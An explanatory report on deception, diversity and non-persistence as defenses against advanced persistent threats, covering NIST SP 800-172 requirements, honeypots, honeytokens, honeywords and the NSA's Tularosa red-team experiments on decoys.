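# Cyber deception, diversity and non-persistence as defenses against advanced persistent threats

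## What do the standards ask for, and what threat do they assume?

Cyber deception, diversity and non-persistence are three types of computer-security defense for organizations that expect a skilled intruder to get past their outer protections. Deception means planting false systems, accounts or files where an intruder is likely to touch them. Diversity means running different products, designs or builds, so that an attack that works on one machine may fail on the next. Non-persistence means keeping machines, data and access rights for only a limited time, so that an intruder's foothold (working access to a machine or account) should disappear when the defender replaces whatever it depends on. Firewalls, passwords and patches serve mainly to keep intruders out, while these three defenses are mainly useful during the dwell time, the period between an intruder's entry and its detection.

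Much of the official vocabulary for these defenses comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes security guidance for the federal government. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues), better known as SP 800-160 Volume 2, describes how engineers can build systems that keep working under attack. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), or SP 800-172, turned some of those ideas into requirements that an agency can write into a contract. NIST circulated a draft revision under the same title (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025) and released the final version on 13 May 2026 as Revision 3 (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), replacing the 2021 edition. It skipped the intervening numbers to match the revision number of a companion publication, SP 800-171.

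### The information and the adversary

Federal agencies share a great deal of sensitive information with outside organizations, including cloud providers, universities, state governments, and companies that process security clearances or develop weapons and satellite systems. Some of this is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires holders to safeguard or share only in limited ways. Classified information has separate rules.

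NIST SP 800-171 sets the baseline for protecting the confidentiality of CUI on contractors' systems. In a bulletin on the 2021 edition of SP 800-172, NIST said it had not designed this baseline to fully address high-end threats. SP 800-172 adds requirements that also protect the information's integrity and availability. They apply only to CUI that belongs to a critical program or a "high value asset", because NIST reasons that capable adversaries are more likely to target such information. Ross and Pillitteri also assume in their draft that the contractor has already satisfied SP 800-171.

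The requirements in SP 800-172 bind a contractor only when an agency includes them in a contract, grant or other agreement. The agency chooses requirements based on its mission and risk assessment, and NIST does not expect any agency to choose them all. The requirements apply only to components that handle the CUI in question or help protect it, so a contractor can reduce the number of components covered by moving that CUI into a separate security domain.

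NIST assumes the adversary is an advanced persistent threat (APT). Ross and colleagues define an APT as an adversary with the expertise and resources to create its own opportunities, using cyber, physical and deceptive means of attack. It seeks a foothold inside the target's infrastructure to exfiltrate information (move it out of the owner's systems), undermine a mission or program, or be in position to do either later. It pursues these aims repeatedly over an extended period and adapts to the defenders' efforts. The 2025 draft adds that an APT tries to avoid detection and extends its footholds. A state usually backs such groups. The law firm Wiley, in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), gives China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as examples.

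An adversary's persistence explains better than its sophistication why NIST plans for failure. Suppose that each attempt on a network has a 1 percent chance of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63 percent after 100 attempts and 87 percent after 200. Real attempts are not independent, since both sides learn from each one, and no one knows the true chance of success for a given network. But when an adversary can keep trying, a small chance per attempt soon adds up to a substantial one. The 2021 requirements likewise state that organizations should assume that, over a long enough period, some percentage of attacks will succeed.

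### Designing for an intruder who stays

In SP 800-160 Volume 2, Ross and colleagues build on that assumption and add a harsher one. They ask engineers to suppose that the adversary will breach the system and then maintain a presence in it. Ordinary incident response begins when somebody finds the intruder. If the intruder may remain unnoticed for months, the defender also needs measures that work when nobody knows where the intruder is, or whether there is one.

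NIST wants systems to have cyber resiliency, which the 2025 draft defines as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to adverse conditions, stresses, attacks or compromises on systems that use cyber resources. Those four abilities are the goals at the top of the framework in SP 800-160 Volume 2. Below them are eight more concrete objectives: prevent or avoid, prepare, continue, constrain, reconstitute, understand, transform and re-architect. Systems achieve these objectives through fourteen techniques, which include deception, diversity and non-persistence as well as more familiar measures such as segmentation, redundancy and monitoring. Each technique is divided into approaches specific enough for an engineer to build.

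For example, an organization that wants to withstand an attack (goal) might try to constrain the damage (objective) through non-persistence (technique), specifically by running a service only while somebody needs it (approach). The framework organizes these choices, but it does not rank the techniques or specify how much of any of them is enough.

The definitions of the three techniques are short, and somewhat broader than everyday usage.

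*Deception* means misleading or confusing the adversary, hiding critical assets from it, or exposing covertly tainted assets to it. It has four approaches. Obfuscation, which includes encryption, hides information or makes it unintelligible. Disinformation gives the adversary false information. Misdirection maintains decoy resources or environments and steers the adversary towards them. Tainting embeds a hidden capability in information or systems that alerts the owner when someone takes them. In this report, a decoy is any asset with no legitimate use, placed so that contact with it is suspicious. A honeypot is a decoy system or service that an intruder can scan or interact with, while a honeytoken is a decoy piece of data, such as a false password.

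*Diversity* means using heterogeneity to minimize common-mode failures, in which one cause makes supposedly separate components fail together. It is aimed especially at attacks that exploit a vulnerability several components share. An organization can diversify its architecture (for instance, by using different operating systems), its designs (by using separately written programs that do the same job), its information sources, its communication paths and its supply chains. The last approach, synthetic diversity, automatically generates many variants of a single program. The standard example is address space layout randomization, which loads the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so an attack that depends on a fixed address will usually fail.

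*Non-persistence* means generating and retaining resources (information, services or connections) only as needed or for a limited time. Examples include a virtual machine that a system creates for one session and then destroys, and a network link that closes after a transfer. The form most directly relevant to an attacker's foothold is a refresh, in which the defender replaces a component with a clean copy from a known, trusted state.

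### The requirements of 2021

Six requirements in the 2021 edition of SP 800-172 draw on these techniques and on two closely related ones, unpredictability and the relocation of resources. Most contain blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters, for details such as which components to cover and how often to act.

Under requirement 3.13.1e, a contractor must create diversity in specified components "to reduce the extent of malicious code propagation". Ross and colleagues explain that organizations standardize on the same hardware and software because it is cheaper and easier to run, but a technique that works on one copy of a component then works on every other copy. They point to modest measures that organizations often take for other reasons, such as running one vendor's products on servers and another's on desktops, and do not insist that a contractor maintain several versions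 of everything. They also acknowledge that smaller organizations may find diversity impractical and that the extra components may bring vulnerabilities of their own.

Requirement 3.13.2e covers unpredictability. Attackers plan on the assumption that a target will stay much the same from day to day, so the contractor must make specified changes to its systems at a specified frequency. Some of the suggested changes are technical, such as randomly shortening how long credentials remain valid. Others involve staff, such as doing routine tasks at different times of day or rotating responsibilities. The changes are meant to create uncertainty that makes an adversary hesitate, miscalculate or become easier to detect.

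The deception requirement, 3.13.3e, is the most open-ended. The contractor must use technical and procedural means "to confuse and mislead adversaries", and the agency specifies which. The discussion covers misdirection into "deception nets", where staff can safely study malicious code and the adversary's methods, data tainted so that its removal can be detected, and false credentials that let the defender follow an intruder's movements. It also suggests mixing false CUI with the real thing, so that a thief loses confidence in everything stolen. The contractor's own engineers might rely on a false document, so the 2021 text tells contractors to coordinate any disinformation with the agency that requires it and to plan how to keep false CUI away from authorized users.

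Under requirement 3.13.5e, a contractor must distribute and relocate specified functions or resources at a set frequency, a practice known as moving target defense. The contractor might shift processing between virtual machines, change network addresses, or split a data set into fragments stored on different components, so that an attacker who compromises one component does not get all the data. According to the requirement's discussion, these changes also make more work for defenders, who will have to adapt their tools and training.

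The remaining two requirements apply non-persistence. Under 3.14.4e the contractor must refresh specified systems from a known, trusted state at a set frequency. This reimaging extends to firmware and includes reinstalling the operating system and applications, applying patches and restoring the configuration. A periodic refresh doesn't require finding the intruder first, which is useful because, as Ross and colleagues note, an organization may struggle to determine whether a component is compromised. The interval should be short enough to stop an attack from spreading or having its intended impact, but not so short that the system becomes unstable. Refreshing also depends on having a clean copy to restore, which a separate requirement, 3.4.1e, addresses by calling for an authoritative repository of approved components.

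Requirement 3.14.5e is the most modest of the group. To limit what an intruder can steal from a server, the contractor must periodically review its persistent storage and remove CUI that it no longer needs. Information it has to keep but does not currently use should go offline.

### How Revision 3 divides them

The law firm Wiley counts 80 new requirements in Revision 3, with 12 withdrawn and 12 significantly changed. The final text keeps all six requirements just described under their old numbers, in a new format. But NIST rewrote them to follow the language of SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, and turned several of their ideas into separate requirements. The Secure Controls Framework, a private catalogue that maps security standards to one another, reproduces the final wording in a 2026 crosswalk. The table pairs old and new requirements by subject.

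| 2021 edition | Revision 3 (2026) | What the contractor must do |
|---|---|---|
| 3.13.1e Diversity | 03.13.01E Heterogeneity | Use a diverse set of information technologies for specified components |
| 3.13.1e Diversity | 03.13.07E Virtualization techniques | Use virtualization to run varied operating systems and applications, and change them at a set frequency |
| 3.13.1e Diversity | Supplier diversity | Obtain specified safeguards from different suppliers |
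| 3.13.2e Unpredictability | 03.13.02E Randomness | Use specified techniques to bring randomness into operations and assets |
| 3.13.3e Confuse and mislead | 03.13.03E Concealment and misdirection | Use specified concealment and misdirection techniques |
| 3.13.3e Confuse and mislead | 03.13.08E Decoys | Include components designed to be the target of attacks, in order to detect, deflect and analyze them |
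| 3.13.3e Confuse and mislead | 03.14.16E Tainting | Embed data or capabilities that show whether CUI has left the organization improperly |
| 3.13.5e Relocation | 03.13.05E Change processing and storage locations | Move specified processing or storage at a set frequency or at random intervals |
| 3.14.4e Refresh | 03.14.04E Refresh from trusted sources | Obtain the software and data for refreshes from specified trusted sources |
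| 3.14.4e Refresh | 03.14.15E Non-persistent components and services | Start specified components from a known state; end them after each session or at a set frequency |
| 3.14.5e Removal of stored CUI | 03.14.05E Non-persistent information | Refresh specified information at a set frequency or generate it on demand |

The decoy requirement has the same number in the 2025 draft and the final text. The only change is the opening verb, from "use" to "include".

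The division gives agencies finer control but also more ways to leave something out. In 2021 a single sentence required the contractor to refresh its systems from a trusted state at some frequency. Revision 3 puts the trusted source in 03.14.04E and the timing in 03.14.15E. An agency that imposed only 03.14.04E would regulate where clean copies come from without requiring anyone to install one. Deception has changed in a similar way. An agency can now demand decoys specifically, whereas a contractor might have met the old requirement with a few false credentials, if the agency had filled in the blank that way. Yet the new requirement doesn't specify how many decoys to use, where to place them or how realistic they must be, so one unconvincing honeypot would seem to meet it.

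The blanks have much the same effect, because NIST assigns no values to them. Under the 2021 edition, the contracting agency sets each value, ideally in coordination with the contractor. The 2025 draft adds that the contractor must set any value that no agency has set. A contractor that rebuilds its servers every hour and one that rebuilds them every year could both comply with the refresh requirement, though an intruder would find the two networks very different. Compliance is therefore weak evidence of how strong a defense is. The edition a contract cites also matters. The Defense Department, for one, still takes the 24 requirements for the top level of its contractor certification program from the 2021 edition.

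### Intended effects, and their standing as evidence

For each requirement, NIST also states the intended effect on an adversary. The five main effects, each with finer subdivisions, are to *redirect* an attack, *preclude* it, *impede* it, *limit* its consequences or *expose* it. The examples below are taken or closely adapted from the discussions in the 2021 edition.

| Effect | Meaning | Example | 2021 requirements with this label |
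|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect | Steer the attack away from what matters | A deception net draws malicious code into a sandbox | 3.13.1e, 3.13.3e |
| Preclude | Stop the attack from occurring or from having an effect | A rebuild wipes out malicious code before the intruder uses it | All six |
| Impede | Make the attack harder, slower or costlier | An intruder has to develop a second exploit for a second operating system | All six |
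| Limit | Reduce how long the damage lasts or how far it extends | Old CUI is gone from a server, so there is less to steal | 3.13.1e, 3.14.4e, 3.14.5e |
| Expose | Let the defender notice the attack and learn from it | A tainted file alerts its owner after a theft | 3.13.2e, 3.13.3e, 3.13.5e |

The right-hand column shows why an organization might want more than one family. Refresh has no "expose" label because a rebuild can evict an intruder without anyone learning that it was there or how it got in. Deception has no "limit" label because an alarm does not by itself contain an intruder. Ross and colleagues therefore advise organizations to aim for as broad a set of effects as their mission allows.

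The table lists what NIST calls "potential" and "desired" effects, not measured results. MITRE, the nonprofit research organization whose staff helped write both SP 800-160 Volume 2 and the 2021 requirements, later mapped controls of this kind to the individual attack techniques in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of how intruders operate. Its analysts call the potential effects in that mapping "testable hypotheses". An analyst considers how an attack technique and a control work, and reasons about how the control ought to affect the technique. The label "expose" next to a decoy means an analyst judged that a decoy could reveal an intruder. It doesn't give a detection rate or a count of false alarms, or specify how skilled the intruder is.

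The labels also vary in ways that measurements would not. In their draft, Ross and Pillitteri describe decoys as deflecting attacks away from operational systems, which sounds like redirection, but they list the effects of decoys as "expose" and "limit". The broader deception requirement of 2021 included "redirect" but not "limit". Both classifications are defensible, and the difference probably comes more from reconsidering the definitions than from new evidence about decoys.

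To test the hypothesis that decoys impede an intruder, an experimenter could have attackers of similar skill work on two networks that are alike except for the decoys, and record how long they take, how far they get and how often the defenders notice them. Similar trials could test diversity and refresh. But few experimenters can recruit attackers who resemble an APT, which can work for months, adapts to what it meets and may already know that the target uses decoys.

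## How do decoys, honeytokens and misdirection work?

An intruder who has just taken over an employee's laptop usually knows little about the rest of the network. They then look for other machines, saved passwords and documents worth stealing, and try whatever they find. Decoys take advantage of this need to explore.

### Hiding the real and showing the false

*Planning and Integrating Deception into Computer Security Defenses* (Almeshekah and Spafford, 2014) applies to computers a scheme from Bell and Whaley's work on military deception. According to Bell and Whaley, every deception both hides something real and shows something false, even if the deceiver is thinking about only one of the two. They distinguish three ways of hiding and three ways of showing.

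| | Technique | What the deceiver does | Example on a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the real | Masking | Makes the real thing undetectable | A server that ignores connections from unfamiliar machines |
| | Repackaging | Makes it look like something else | A design database labelled as a print server |
| | Dazzling | Confuses it with other things | Fifty false servers beside fifty real ones |
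| Showing the false | Mimicking | Copies something that exists | A false server that answers a scan as a real one would |
| | Inventing | Creates something new | A false archive with a security flaw no real server has |
| | Decoying | Draws attention away from what matters | A planted email about a false finance server |

In the table, "decoying" has a narrower meaning than the everyday word "decoy", which covers most of the entries. Repackaging can also disguise real systems as honeypots. Almeshekah and Spafford describe work by Rowe and colleagues, who did this with critical systems so that attackers would avoid them.

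### Decoy machines

Honeypots differ in how much of a computer they simulate. *A Virtual Honeypot Framework* (Provos, 2004) distinguishes low-interaction honeypots, which simulate only parts of a system (such as its replies to network requests), from high-interaction honeypots, which simulate all of it. A high-interaction honeypot is often a real machine, and an intruder can take it over completely.

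Provos's own program, Honeyd, is a low-interaction honeypot that lets one computer pose as thousands. The router forwards traffic for unused network addresses to the Honeyd computer, which looks up what kind of machine to imitate at each address and replies accordingly. The replies have to be right in small details, because intruders often identify a machine's operating system by sending it unusual packets and noting quirks in the responses. The scanning tool Nmap has a database of these quirks, which Honeyd uses to make the headers of each outgoing packet match the system it is imitating.

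Honeyd's simulated services don't give an intruder a complete system to work in, so the defender sees the attempted break-in but little of what the intruder would have done next. With a high-interaction honeypot, the defender can log an intruder's keystrokes even when the network traffic is encrypted, and can observe attacks nobody has seen before. But each one costs more to install and maintain, and it gives an intruder a working computer.

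A shallow imitation may be enough to detect someone already inside a network. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) describes a test network with 50 real hosts and 50 decoys, half posing as Windows machines and half as Linux. When scanned, a decoy reported almost the same open ports and services as its real counterpart. It responded to nothing else, so every attempt to exploit it failed. A failed exploit does not reveal that a machine is a decoy, because exploits often fail against real machines too, whether because the attacker mistypes a command, the tool is faulty, or some other defense blocks it. In Bell and Whaley's terms, these decoys combined dazzling, mimicking and inventing. Almeshekah and Spafford call dazzling the weakest form of hiding, since the real machines stay in view and an intruder may still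 pick one.

### False data, and trails that lead to it

A honeytoken doesn't need a machine of its own. An early article from Symantec (2003) gives the example of a hospital that adds a fake patient called John F. Kennedy to its records. Hundreds of employees may have access to the database, and it is hard to write rules for which of them should read which record. But no one has a legitimate reason to read the fake record, so the hospital can watch for anyone who does.

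The defender needs some way to notice that a honeytoken has been used, and each method can fail. A database can log access to a false record, but an intruder who controls the database may be able to switch off the log. A network sensor can search traffic for a unique string, such as a false credit card number, but will miss it if the traffic is encrypted. A document can contain a hidden link that contacts the defender's server when the document is opened, but this won't raise an alert if the thief opens it on a computer with no internet connection. The online service Canarytokens supplies tokens of this kind. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating honeytokens, credits the service with industrializing the idea.

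False credentials avoid some of these problems, because an intruder usually has to try a password to find out whether it works. In another of the Symantec article's examples, the defender plants an email in senior managers' mailboxes that appears to come from the security help desk. It gives the chief financial officer a login and password for a finance server, which is really a honeypot. An intruder reading the managers' mail may well try to log in. If each mailbox contains a different password, the defender also learns which mailbox the intruder has read. The defender can put files such as false budgets and salary lists on the honeypot to find out what the intruder is looking for.

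This is misdirection in NIST's sense. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls the planted pointers "breadcrumbs", according to Digital Watch's *UK's cybersecurity centre seeks contributions to build comprehensive cyber deception evidence base*. A trail might start with a password saved on an employee's laptop, where the employee never looks but an intruder's tools will search. The password opens a decoy file server that holds documents with hidden links. The defender gets a chance to notice the intruder at each step. Almeshekah and Spafford stress that most of what the adversary sees should be true, so the decoy server might follow the company's real naming scheme and contain some genuine but unimportant files.

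### Honeywords

Defenders sometimes create false user accounts and wait for somebody to log in to them, but an intruder may be able to tell invented usernames from real ones. Juels and Rivest (2013), in *Honeywords*, proposed hiding the decoys inside real accounts instead. Login systems normally store hashes of passwords, which are the outputs of a function that is hard to reverse. A thief who copies the file of hashes can still guess likely passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. Having found one, the thief can log in as that user without appearing suspicious. Juels and Rivest's scheme makes such a login risky:

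1. For each user, the login server stores the hashes of 20 passwords in random order. One is the user's real password and the other 19 are honeywords.
2. A separate, hardened machine called the honeychecker stores only the position of the real password in the list, say position 13.
3. When someone tries to log in, the server hashes what they typed. If the result is not in that user's list, the password is simply wrong.
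4. If the result is in the list, the server sends its position to the honeychecker. Position 13 is a normal login, and any other position sets off an alarm.

If the honeywords are indistinguishable from the real password, a thief who cracks all 20 hashes has a 5 percent chance of choosing correctly and a 95 percent chance of setting off the alarm. A thief who breaks into only the honeychecker gets just a list of positions. If a thief steals both sets of data, the honeywords add no protection.

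However, it is hard to make honeywords convincing. One of Juels and Rivest's methods replaces the last few characters of the real password at random. This works if the user chose a random ending, but they point out that anyone could pick "57\*flavors" out of a list that also contains "57\*flavrbn" and "57\*flavctz".

Huang, Bauer and Reiter (2023), in *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy*, tested a harder case, in which the thief already has the same user's passwords from other sites. They used leaked passwords from about 196 million users, nearly half of whom reused passwords. With 19 honeywords per account, even the best method they tried let the thief find the real password without raising an alarm 54 percent of the time, against an ideal of 5 percent. Using 99 honeywords reduced this only to 47 percent.

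Thieves can avoid the alarm more often by choosing which accounts to attack. With a 54 percent miss rate, a thief who picked five accounts at random would have about a 5 percent chance (0.54⁵) of getting into all of them without an alarm, if the attempts were independent. That might be tolerable. But in at least 43 percent of the accounts, one of the 20 candidates exactly matched a password that the user had elsewhere. On those accounts every method missed the thief at least 93 percent of the time, so under the same assumption the chance of getting into five would be at least about 70 percent (0.93⁵).

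Making honeywords more similar to the real password helps against thieves but makes false alarms easier to trigger. Huang and colleagues considered an attacker who had not stolen the password file but knew one user's real password and could make 1,000 login attempts. Against the method that was best at fooling thieves, this attacker could trigger a false breach alarm about 89 percent of the time. When a single honeyword was enough to raise the alarm, the rate was at least 27 percent for every method.

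Protecting users from typos involves a similar tradeoff. For passwords that end in three digits, Juels and Rivest suggest choosing honeywords whose endings differ from the real one, and from each other, by multiples of 13. Mistyping one digit or swapping two neighbouring digits then never produces a honeyword. But this leaves only about 76 possible endings besides the real one, and 19 of them are honeywords. Someone who knew the password and the rule could hit a honeyword with about one guess in four, compared with one in 53 if the endings were chosen freely.

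A more basic limitation of honeywords against an APT is that Juels and Rivest assume the thief does not remain on the login system. An intruder who does remain can capture new passwords as users create them, and might tamper with the login routine itself. Honeywords can therefore detect the use of a stolen password file, but they are not a general defense for a compromised login server. Das and Kundu (2025), in *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security*, say that no major authentication platform has adopted honeywords, partly because common login frameworks have no standard way to connect a honeychecker.

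### Why an alert from a decoy is informative

Most intrusion detectors look for suspicious behavior among a large amount of ordinary activity. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms are the main limit on detectors' performance, because intrusions are so rare.

Suppose a detector watches 10,000 sessions, one of which is hostile. It always flags the hostile session, but it also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. That makes about 100 false alarms and one true alarm, so the probability that a given alarm is real is

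1 / (1 + 0.01 × 9,999) ≈ 1 percent.

Now suppose that the same network contains a decoy, which only one harmless session in 100,000 touches by accident. Suppose also that the intruder has just a 50 percent chance of touching it. On average there will be 0.1 false alarms and 0.5 true ones, so the probability that an alarm is real is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 83 percent.

The decoy misses half of the intrusions, but its alarms are more than 80 times as likely to be real. Lance Spitzner, who did much to popularize honeypots, illustrated the same advantage by comparing 5,000 daily alerts from ordinary tools with the 5 or 10 that a honeypot might produce, though these figures were not measurements (Spitzner, in *HoneyTokens*, a 2003 mailing-list post).

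The result depends heavily on legitimate activity almost never touching the decoy. If an automatic backup program or inventory scanner caused 1 percent of harmless sessions to touch it, only about 0.5 percent of its alarms would be real, a smaller share than for the ordinary detector. The absence of an alarm is also much less informative than an alarm, because an intruder in this example would not touch the decoy half the time.

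### Numbers, lures and real traffic

Whether an intruder has a 50 percent chance of touching a decoy, or a much smaller one, depends on how many decoys there are and where the defender puts them. Consider first an intruder who picks hosts at random. On a network with 50 real hosts and 50 decoys, the probability that five different probes all avoid the decoys is

(50/100) × (49/99) × (48/98) × (47/97) × (46/96) ≈ 3 percent.

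This is an excellent result for the defender, but few organizations will want to double the number of machines that appear on their network. With 10 decoys among 1,000 hosts, an intruder who makes 20 random probes has only an 18 percent chance of hitting one. To raise that chance to 95 percent by numbers alone, the defender would need about 140 decoys among the 1,000.

Making the decoys more attractive is usually cheaper. Suppose each of the 10 decoys is ten times as likely to draw a probe as each of the 990 real hosts, perhaps because it looks unpatched or has "backup" in its name. The chance that any one probe hits a decoy rises from 1 percent to 100/(100 + 990), or about 9 percent. Over 20 independent probes, the chance of at least one hit rises from 18 percent to about 85 percent. A factor of ten is plausible. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter,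 2022) describes an exercise in which decoys made up 19 percent of the machines but received 83 percent of the exploits launched by a red team (security professionals hired to play the attackers). That is about 21 times as many exploits per decoy as per real machine. The exercise involved only one team of three people, though, and they may have retried exploits that kept failing.

These calculations still assume that the intruder probes without knowing which hosts are in use. A patient intruder can see which servers a compromised laptop regularly contacts and go only to those. Alarms from decoys are informative because legitimate users don't contact decoys, but for the same reason, an intruder who follows real traffic will avoid decoys scattered at random, no matter how many there are. In a later phase of the same exercise, the red team had read the decoy system's user guide and avoided detection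 by sending no packets on the network.

The defender's best response is to put decoys where such an intruder will look, such as false credentials on real laptops or a false server in a real list of bookmarks. Artificial traffic to the decoys may also help, but the defender then has to exclude that traffic from the alarms. An intruder who took over a machine that generates it might be able to contact the decoys without setting off an alarm.

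### How decoys fail

Some decoys are easy to recognize. Almeshekah and Spafford give the example of a system that answers every unauthorized request for a network port with the same deceptive port number. An attacker who has seen this once will know what it means the next time. They recommend making the deceptive response look identical to the normal one while the system secretly monitors or isolates the connection. *PHANTOM* similarly criticizes existing honeytoken services for using static tokens. If a defender builds every decoy from one template, an intruder who identifies one can identify the rest. Varying the decoys helps, as does asking colleagues who did not build them to try to pick them out. Even so, Almeshekah and Spafford advise against treating deception as a primary defense. If an intruder recognizes the decoys, the network should be no easier to attack than it was without them.

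A convincing decoy can become unconvincing if the company upgrades its real servers but not the false one, or if the newest document on the decoy is two years old. Ferguson-Walter says that keeping an elaborate honeypot safe, realistic, interesting and current takes more effort than many organizations can spare, and suggests that simple decoys and honeytokens will suit most networks better. Defenders can also build decoys automatically from the same templates as real machines, so that one update changes both. *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports a warning from an NCSC pilot that badly configured tools may miss threats and create a false sense of security. A decoy with a broken alarm looks the same as one that nobody has touched, so defenders need to set off each decoy from time to time and check that the alert arrives.

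Provos notes that an intruder with full control of a high-interaction honeypot can use it to launch further attacks. The defender can put the honeypot on an isolated network, restrict its outgoing connections and keep real credentials off it. However, if the restrictions are too tight, the intruder may become suspicious because this server, unlike the others, can't reach anything. Low-interaction honeypots reduce the risk by never offering a complete system, although the software that runs them can also have vulnerabilities.

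Alerts are also useless if nobody acts on them. A decoy alarm that joins a queue of thousands of ordinary alerts loses most of the advantage shown in the base-rate calculation. It should go directly to one person who has the authority to disconnect a machine and has practiced doing it. An automated response is faster, but attackers can exploit it. Juels and Rivest list responses to a honeyword that range from extra logging to shutting down the system and making every user choose a new password. If the shutdown were automatic, anyone who could guess a honeyword could cause an outage.

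Innocent employees will sometimes touch a decoy. The Symantec article warns that somebody who copies a false research plan may be a spy or just a confused employee, and recommends using other tools to establish their intent. With honeywords, Das and Kundu expect false alarms from typing mistakes and phone autocorrection. The defender can reduce such accidents by keeping decoys out of shared folders that people browse, and by accounting for backup programs and scanners in advance. The defender can also wait for a second sign before raising a serious alarm. Opening a false document and then trying the password inside is much less ambiguous than only opening it. But waiting can also mean missing real thefts. When Huang and colleagues required enough honeywords before an alarm to bring false alarms close to zero, every method that achieved this missed more than 81 percent of thefts.

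## What happened when skilled attackers met decoys in controlled experiments?

A decoy's value depends on how often skilled attackers touch it and how much effort they then waste. Researchers, several of them from the US National Security Agency (NSA), have tried to measure both by having people attack test networks with and without decoys.

### A pilot with one red team

NSA researchers began with a pilot, published as *Friend or Faux*, the same exercise in which decoys drew most of a three-person red team's exploits. The team attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart, and explained its thinking aloud. The first time, the researchers didn't mention decoys. Ferguson-Walter reports that when exploits failed, the testers blamed their typing or their tools and didn't suspect the machines.

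The researchers then told the team about the decoys. This made the testers more cautious but no better at recognizing decoys. They began avoiding Windows XP machines, whose obvious weaknesses now looked like bait, and moved on to Windows 7, although the network had real machines and decoys running each system. For the third attack, the researchers removed the decoys but told the team that some were present. The testers spent much of their time looking for decoys, labelled some real machines as decoys with great confidence, and never concluded that there were none.

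The transcripts in *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense* (Ferguson-Walter, 2020) show how such mistakes happened. One tester called a real machine "very well cloaked" because its valid username did not appear where the tester expected it. The team also treated a surname made up entirely of consonants as a clue that a machine was a decoy.

The team avoided detection only the fourth time, when it had the user guide. The pilot had no control group, though, and the same three people learned something from each attack that could affect the next.

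### The Tularosa study

In the much larger follow-up, the Tularosa study, 139 professional red teamers each spent a day attacking an identical copy of a simulated company network. *The Tularosa Study*, the paper on its design, calls it the largest study of its kind on professional red teamers that its authors know of. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues analyzed 123 participants after excluding 15 from two sessions with technical or scheduling problems and one who did not meet the selection criteria.

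The researchers randomly assigned participants to four conditions. Some faced only the network's 50 real machines, while others also faced the 50 decoys that answered scans. Within each group, some participants received the warning "There may be deception on the network."

Every participant had the same attack laptop and the same instructions. They were told to imagine they belonged to an APT with a foothold in the company, and to collect as much useful information as they could without compromising future operations. They averaged eight years' experience in cybersecurity, including about four in breaking into networks.

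| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Mean successful exploits reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Mean EternalBlue alerts on real machines | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Participants seen taking valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Mean minutes to first decoy alert | n/a | n/a | 20.6 | 11.7 |
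| Participants who tried to log in to a decoy | n/a | n/a | 22 | 11 |

EternalBlue, in the third row, is a well-known exploit against Windows file sharing. The researchers had deliberately left several machines open to it.

Participants who faced decoys reported far fewer successful exploits. If decoys had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 1 in 90 experiments (p = .011). These are self-reports, and participants varied greatly in how much they wrote, from one who sent 304 messages during the day to the 13 percent who sent none. But recordings of network traffic are consistent with the reports. Participants who faced decoys sent about 25 percent less data to the real machines and made roughly half as many detectable EternalBlue attempts against them.

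The evidence that decoys reduced theft is weaker. Thirteen of the 63 participants without decoys showed signs of having taken valuable files, compared with six of the 60 with decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues report a p-value of .055, just above the usual .05 threshold, but later in the paper they call the reduction significant. A standard chi-square test that counts people, regardless of how many files each one took, gives a p-value of about .10. The researchers identified thefts by searching screen recordings for certain types of file, so they missed some other methods of stealing data.

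Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful exploit against a real machine. This perfect detection rate mainly reflects how freely the participants scanned, because a single packet to a decoy was enough to cause an alert, and anyone who scanned the whole network would cause one almost at once.

The decoys do not seem to have been especially attractive. They received 35 percent of participants' packets, and their addresses appeared in 52 percent of the commands that contained an address. Decoys made up half of the machines, so an attacker with no preference would have given them about 50 percent of each. The share of packets may be lower because a decoy that only answers scans can't sustain a long exchange. Decoys in the pilot did draw far more than their share of exploits, but a defender should not count on decoys to attract disproportionate attention,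 at least when they look much like the other machines.

The study also can't separate the effects of deception from those of a bigger network. Participants with decoys had 100 machines to examine in the same number of hours, and another 50 ordinary real machines might have slowed them too. Ferguson-Walter says the team considered replacing half of the real machines with decoys, but chose to add decoys because defenders do so in practice.

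### Does it help to warn the attacker?

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys had the greatest effect when participants knew deception might be present. This contradicts a common belief that deception works only if it is secret.

The study gives good evidence that decoys still work when attackers receive a vague warning. Participants who faced decoys and received the warning did worse than the control group on most measures. It is less clear that adding the warning worked better than decoys alone. Warned participants reported 1.9 successful exploits and unwarned ones 2.3, a small difference compared with the drop from the control group's 8.4. The gap in EternalBlue attempts was larger (0.9 against 2.9), but the paper's significant result for this measure compares the warned group with the control group, so it combines the effects of the warning and the decoys.

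A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect, although warned participants reported 4.8 successes, compared with 8.4 in the control group. Some of them blamed deception that wasn't there, and one complained of "going down rabbit holes that led me nowhere." Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect the simulated network was too tidy, and that a real one would have more oddities for a suspicious attacker to misinterpret.

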